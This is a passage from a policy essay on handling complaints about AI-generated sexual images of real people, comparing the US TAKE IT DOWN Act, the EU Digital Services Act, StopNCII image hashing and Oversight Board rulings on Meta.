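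Equal citizenship is a better guide to who should make the general rule than to whether a particular picture of a woman should exist. It seems to favour the plain average, because every adult gets one vote regardless of expertise. But the 100 raters are not an electorate, because a company recruited them and nobody authorised them to decide for the woman in the photo. Equal citizens can also vote for a rule that gives each of them control over sexual images of themselves, so that everyone has the same veto.

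These reasons support asking people different questions instead of averaging all their answers. If a picture needs the depicted person's consent, raters' scores shouldn't override her refusal. Weighted scores are most useful for other pictures, such as an edit that makes a disabled colleague look helpless. In that case, scores from people with the same disability should count for more than scores from strangers who may not notice what is wrong.

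### Which decisions do people accept?

A carefully designed rule may still fail if people refuse to accept it. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions about whether to remove disputed posts. They told participants that a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had made each decision, but the researchers had actually assigned the decisions at random. Participants answered five questions, including whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score with a 20-point range.

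Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. They also scored a point higher than contractors, but that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers had expected juries to do best because juries are independent and represent ordinary people, but many participants worried that jurors would follow their own beliefs. About half of participants considered the algorithm the most impartial of the four, but only 30% chose it as the most trustworthy.

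Agreeing with the decision mattered much more than who had made it. Strongly agreeing with an outcome, rather than strongly disagreeing, made a difference of about 7.4 points. So a provider that switched from an algorithm to an expert panel would probably still face complaints from most of the people who disliked its decisions.

The experiment doesn't show whom the depicted person would trust. Participants were bystanders judging posts that involved violence, hate speech or misinformation, and only 3% of the participants were Black. They read very short descriptions of each process, so some may have imagined a panel of experts who agreed with them. The experiment also didn't include software that imitates a jury, which might seem as biased as a jury and as opaque as an algorithm.

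### Does weighting hide the provider's choice?

Any of these methods lets a company present its own decision as the verdict of a jury or a community. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call it "abdication of responsibility". A company could choose a jury that it expects to approve profitable pictures, then blame the jury when somebody complains. The company also chooses the threshold. If it blocked pictures at 1.2 instead of 2, the headscarf edit would be blocked under the plain average, without any change in the weights.

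Gordon and colleagues reply that ordinary filters involve the same choice, but less visibly. The raters behind their standard model were 74% white on average, so anyone using it had in effect appointed a mostly white jury, perhaps without knowing. This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks the plain average is neutral, but it doesn't show that the provider should choose the alternative.

Gordon and colleagues also propose publishing the composition of each jury and letting people test other compositions. Outsiders could then challenge the choice of jurors, much as lawyers in an American court can object when the other side removes jurors for an improper reason. The researchers insist that the company remains responsible for what its filter does.

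Publishing the weights would be an improvement, but people would also need to know the threshold, how the provider recruited its raters, and which pictures it never sent them. The provider could show how the result changes under several reasonable weightings. The exact choice hardly matters if a picture fails under all of them. But if the result depends on whether Muslim raters get 33% or 42% of the weight, the provider should explain its choice by what those raters know and what they stand to lose.

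Openness doesn't let anyone outside the company change the weights. Gordon and colleagues imagine the founder of a social network inviting its members to test different juries and agree on one. That would work less well for an image generator, because many of the people depicted never joined the service. A provider would have to invite people who don't use its product, including some who wish it didn't exist, and commit in advance to following their decision or publicly explaining why it hadn't.

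## Who should be able to complain, and who should decide the complaint?

Even when everyone accepts a rule, people will still disagree about individual pictures. A provider can require consent for nudes of real people, but some made without consent will get past its checks, and others will come from software that has no checks. A rule also can't show whether a woman agreed to a particular picture. Her friends may be sure it shows her while strangers don't recognize anyone, and the man who posted it may insist that she asked him to. Somebody has to decide such disputes once the picture is public, and the result often depends on who is allowed to complain and how long the decision takes.

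### Two days to remove a picture

Suppose the student makes a realistic nude of his classmate and posts it on an American social network. The removal procedure in the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lets her, or someone she has authorised, ask the platform to take it down. The request must be in writing and contain four things:

1. her signature or her representative's
2. enough information for the platform to find the picture
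3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform confirm this
4. contact details

She doesn't have to show that the picture harmed her or find out who posted it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the platform doesn't have to verify her claim or even her identity. It has 48 hours after she files to remove the picture. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about. In practice her word about consent is usually enough, so the procedure comes close to giving her a veto.

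The veto covers only published pictures of nudity or sexual acts, so it wouldn't help her against the bikini picture or help a Muslim woman whose headscarf someone has removed. The student could also generate a new nude in a slightly different pose, and she would have to complain again. Whole communities can get around bans too. Ding and colleagues report that after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, many members went to a website devoted to sexual deepfakes.

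The Act does not give her the right to sue a platform that misses the deadline. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the deadline.

### The FTC's first months

Platforms had a year to prepare before the FTC began enforcing the Take It Down Act on 19 May. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) lists a website for reporting platforms and penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. A company that ignored 100 valid requests could therefore owe about $5.3 million. The week before enforcement began, the agency sent reminders to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and others, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026).

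The FTC then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, because they appeared to have no process for requesting removal. According to the FTC's template, the letters are not formal findings that a company broke the law. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained what to do if 48 hours passed without a response. In October, the FTC (2026) sued a company that allegedly misled victims of sextortion by promising to identify the criminals and end the attacks, but that case concerned a paid service, not a platform that left pictures up.

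As of early December, the agency does not appear to have sued any platform for breaking the removal rules. Most platforms may be complying, or the agency may still be investigating those that aren't. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or refuse, so outsiders have little evidence of whether platforms comply.

### Could someone remove a lawful picture?

While Congress was debating the bill, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that 48 hours was too short for platforms, especially small ones, to check claims. It expected them to remove lawful satire, journalism and political speech to avoid legal risk. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), another digital rights group, led a letter to the Senate with similar objections. Tech Policy Press' *Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns as TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes* quotes its warning of a "censorious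 impact". EFF's later list of signatories includes the Authors Guild and SIECUS, a sex education group. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an article in the journal of the state attorneys general's association, NAAG, also says that the law has no safeguards against false or malicious complaints.

The Act's wording supports part of the objection. The criminal offence excludes matters of public concern and anything the person voluntarily exposed in public, but the removal section has neither exclusion. If a reporter posts a photo of someone who marched naked through a city in protest, the marcher might be able to get it removed even though posting it was not a crime. The Act also protects platforms from claims over images they remove in good faith, even if the images turn out to be lawful, but gives no similar protection to platforms that refuse a removal request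 in good faith.

President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the TAKE IT DOWN Act himself, and EFF's *TAKE IT DOWN Act One Pager* treats this as a plan to censor criticism. A request to remove a picture of a president polishing an executive's shoes would be invalid because the picture isn't intimate, but someone at the platform has to look at the picture to see that.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, the bill's sponsors, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, stressed its support among victims' groups, law enforcement and technology companies. Turkheimer, a supporter, answered the critics more directly in a story carried by Gaming Latest, contrasting "a real harm" that many people already experience with "sort of a hypothetical problem" for speech. The speech problem could only be hypothetical before the procedure existed, and it is still hard to measure. There seems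 to be no public count of false notices since May 2026, and people who lose a lawful post have no official way to contest the removal that would leave a record.

Under American copyright law, the person who posted removed material can declare that the removal was a mistake, and the platform puts it back after about two weeks unless the copyright owner sues. If the same procedure applied to intimate images, the student who posted a nude of his classmate could make that declaration, and she would have to go to court to keep it offline. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) suggests that Congress may have left out such a procedure to spare victims further harm, though it expects people to exploit its absence. Congress could have avoided both problems with an appeal that keeps the picture down during the review.

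The lack of an appeal can even hurt the person depicted. Suppose the woman who had a mastectomy posts a nude photo of herself to show other patients the results of her surgery, and her former husband signs a removal request in her name. The platform doesn't have to check who he is, and if it removes the photo, the Act gives her no way to get it back. If the platform messaged the account that posted the photo, she could probably expose the fraud within the two days.

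It is unclear whether platforms may insist on such checks. The law firm ZwillGen says perhaps the most significant open question about the Act is what triggers the duty to remove. The FTC advises platforms to give each request a number, accept requests from people without accounts, and tell requesters whether the picture has been removed "or if not, why". That last piece of advice implies that platforms can refuse some requests.

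If the student sends the nude to an encrypted group chat, which only its members can read, the company running the service can't search for it. The Act exempts email but doesn't clearly exempt private messaging, and EFF fears that companies will give up encryption to comply. Victims often rely on encryption, for instance to contact people who can help them leave an abusive partner.

### Complaints in the European Union and Britain

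Yokota (2026) points out in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* that the EU's ban on nudification systems does not guarantee that any particular post comes down. Complaints about posts fall mainly under the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone, including a friend or a stranger, notify a platform of illegal content. The sender must identify where the content is, explain why it is illegal, and normally give their name and email address. The procedure covers everything that EU or national law forbids, so it could apply to the bikini picture in a country whose law gives people control over their image.

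The Digital Services Act requires the platform to decide promptly and objectively, but it sets no deadline in hours. If the platform removes a post, it must tell the person who posted it why. Both that person and the complainant then have at least six months to appeal within the company, free of charge, and software alone may not decide the appeal. Either can also take the dispute to court or to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding. Small companies are exempt from most of the appeal rules. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing notices from people who keep sending plainly unfounded ones. These rules meet most of the American critics' objections, although the classmate may have to wait longer than two days.

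Elsewhere, fixed deadlines are becoming more common. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a 2026 decision about Instagram, gives the limit as 24 hours in India and 48 hours in the United Kingdom. Ofcom, which is also investigating X over Grok, wants British platforms to do more than wait for complaints. In 2025 it proposed that some services automatically detect known intimate images. On 9 September 2026, it told companies they had only weeks left to introduce safeguards against the spread of unlawful intimate images, including deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026).

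### Matching pictures by their fingerprints

A woman who reports a nude of herself usually has to let a stranger at the company look at it. StopNCII, a free service for adults run by the British charity SWGfL, reduces that intrusion. She selects the picture on her own phone or computer, which converts it into a string of characters called a hash. Only the hash leaves her device. Participating platforms compare it with the pictures people post and can act on a match.

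The simplest kind of fingerprint changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. For photos, platforms therefore use fingerprints that change only slightly when the picture does. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, summarises the pattern of light and dark in a picture as 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of those positions. Facebook's guidance suggests treating two pictures as the same if they differ in 31 or fewer, which usually catches a copy that someone has resized or compressed.

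However, a newly generated nude gets a new fingerprint, even if it shows the same woman in the same room. She also needs a copy of the picture to make the fingerprint, so the system can't help someone who has only heard that a picture exists. StopNCII never sees the picture, so it can't tell whether it is intimate or shows the person who submitted it. A politician could, for example, submit the fingerprint of a cartoon. A moderator at the platform can catch this by looking at the matching post, so although the woman doesn't have to send her picture to anyone, someone at the company may still see it.

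The American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service, *Take It Down*, for pictures taken before someone turned 18. The FTC encourages platforms to share the fingerprints of pictures they have removed with both services. One successful complaint could then block copies of a picture on many sites, even if the platform removed it by mistake.

| | Take It Down Act | Digital Services Act | StopNCII |
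|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process | The depicted person or an authorised representative | Anyone | The adult in the picture |
| What they must supply | Signature, location, statement about consent, contact details | Location, reasons it is illegal, usually name and email | A fingerprint made on their own device |
| Time limit | 48 hours | Prompt decision, no fixed limit | None of its own |
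| Appeal for the person who posted it | None in the Act | Within the company, then outside it | Depends on the platform |

### An Indian and an American public figure

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) compares two complaints that Meta handled very differently. The first concerned an Instagram account that shared only AI-generated or manipulated images of Indian women. It had posted a nude image of a well-known Indian woman, seen from behind with her face visible. A user reported the image as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case.

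The second picture, posted in a Facebook group for AI creations, showed a nude woman resembling an American public figure being groped. Another user had posted an identical image earlier, and Meta's specialists had removed it and added its fingerprint to a bank of forbidden pictures, so software took down the new copy without anyone having to complain. Here the appeal to the Board came from the person who had posted the picture, who claimed to have wanted only to entertain people.

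The Board asked Meta why it had banked the American picture but not the Indian one. Meta replied that it had learned from press reports that the American picture was spreading, but had no such reports about the Indian one. It banked the Indian picture after the Board asked. Meta's rules on intimate images also counted press reports of a leak as a sign that the person hadn't consented.

Press coverage can be good evidence about a film star, but newspapers are unlikely to report on a nude of the classmate. The Board worried that women outside the public eye would have to either put up with such pictures or find and report every copy themselves. Coverage also measures how many people are interested in a woman, not whether she agreed to the picture.

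The Board recommended that Meta treat signs that a sexual picture was AI-generated or manipulated as evidence that the person depicted didn't consent. It accepted that this would sometimes remove a picture the person had agreed to. It rejected a broader presumption that would also have covered real intimate photos, because it expected too many wrongful removals and thought Meta's automated tools couldn't apply the rule.

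Meta changed less than the Board had asked for. In October 2025 it added AI-generated pictures to its definition of non-consensual intimate imagery, but it still required a separate sign that the person had not consented. Meta also kept its ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" under bullying. The Board had wanted that rule to use the word "non-consensual". An Indian organisation that helps victims get such pictures removed said it had never heard of the rule.

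### When a friend reports the picture

The 2026 decision shows how that missing sign of consent affected a woman who wasn't famous. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, apparently made with AI, of a woman adjusting a tight dress so that her underwear showed in a few frames. Meta's software flagged it the next day, but nobody reviewed it. Two users then reported it, and one appealed to the Board, explaining that the woman was a friend who had not consented and had already closed her account.

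When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists left the video up and restricted it to adults. They said they had no indication that it showed "a real person", because the woman herself hadn't reported it. Meta said the video would have broken its rules if she had. The Board overturned the decision and held that AI-generated sexual impersonation is non-consensual by default.

Meta discounted friends' reports because it can't reliably verify whether friends speak for the person depicted, and because some would make false claims about pictures posted by consenting adults. This is a fair reason not to treat a friend's report as the woman's own refusal. But hardly any moderator would recognise the classmate, while a friend can say who she is and perhaps supply the holiday photo that the student used. Victims also often learn about a picture from somebody else. Taylor, from the Australian interviews,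 found out when messages reached her at work.

The Board proposed that users name trusted "connected accounts" in advance to report on their behalf. A woman could then choose her sister and leave out an uncle who threatens her. The proposal helps less if someone never expected to need it, and the woman in the video had no account, so she could not have named anyone. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to consider reports from any user who recognises a person who has no account. The Board rejected automatic face matching because of its risks to privacy and its record of bias.

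When a friend reports a sexual picture, the platform could hide it temporarily, ask the person who posted it for evidence of consent, and contact the woman shown if it has a safe way to do so. If she says she agreed to the picture, it goes back up. A stranger's report deserves less weight on consent, but it can still prompt someone to look, and nobody looked at the first reports in the Indian case or in this one. The American procedure doesn't require the platform to look at a friend's report, because a friend can't file a valid request without the woman's authorisation. The friend would have to tell her first, which may be right anyway, though some people would rather not learn about a picture that is already gone.

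### Which mistake is worse?

A platform can mistakenly leave up a picture that wrongs someone, or remove one that doesn't. Leaving up a picture that wrongs someone mostly harms the person depicted, who in the worst cases can be killed. The Board's 2024 decision cites reports that an 18-year-old in Pakistan's Kohistan region was shot dead by her father and uncle after an altered photo of her with a man went viral. Wrongly removing a picture harms whoever posted it and the people who would have seen it. They may lose a joke, a piece of journalism or, like the patient with the surgery photo, a picture of themselves.

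The harm from each kind of mistake suggests how sure a platform should be before it acts. If wrongly leaving a picture up is *H* times as bad as wrongly removing it, removal does less expected harm when the chance that the complaint is sound exceeds 1/(*H* + 1). If *H* is 9 for a realistic nude, the platform should remove it when that chance is more than 10%. For a satirical picture of a minister on the day before an election, the two mistakes might be equally bad, and the chance would have to exceed 50%. These figures are invented, and people will disagree about *H*, but the two pictures clearly need different thresholds.

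If a quick appeal halves the harm of a wrongful removal, *H* for the nude rises from 9 to 18, and the threshold falls to about 5%. Fast removal is therefore easier to justify when the person who posted the picture can get a prompt answer. Critics who want an appeal and victims' groups who want speed thus have less reason to disagree than the debate over the Act suggests.

Only the platform can act within hours, so it has to make the first decision. It shouldn't also make the final one, because it may prefer whatever is cheapest, and in the Indian case its system closed two complaints that nobody had reviewed. The Oversight Board is more independent and can force Meta to remove or restore a post, but its recommendations about rules are only advisory. It is also slow, and in March 2026 it was still consulting experts about the video from the previous September. A body like that can correct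 the rule for later complaints, but it is too slow to help the classmate, who needs an answer within days.
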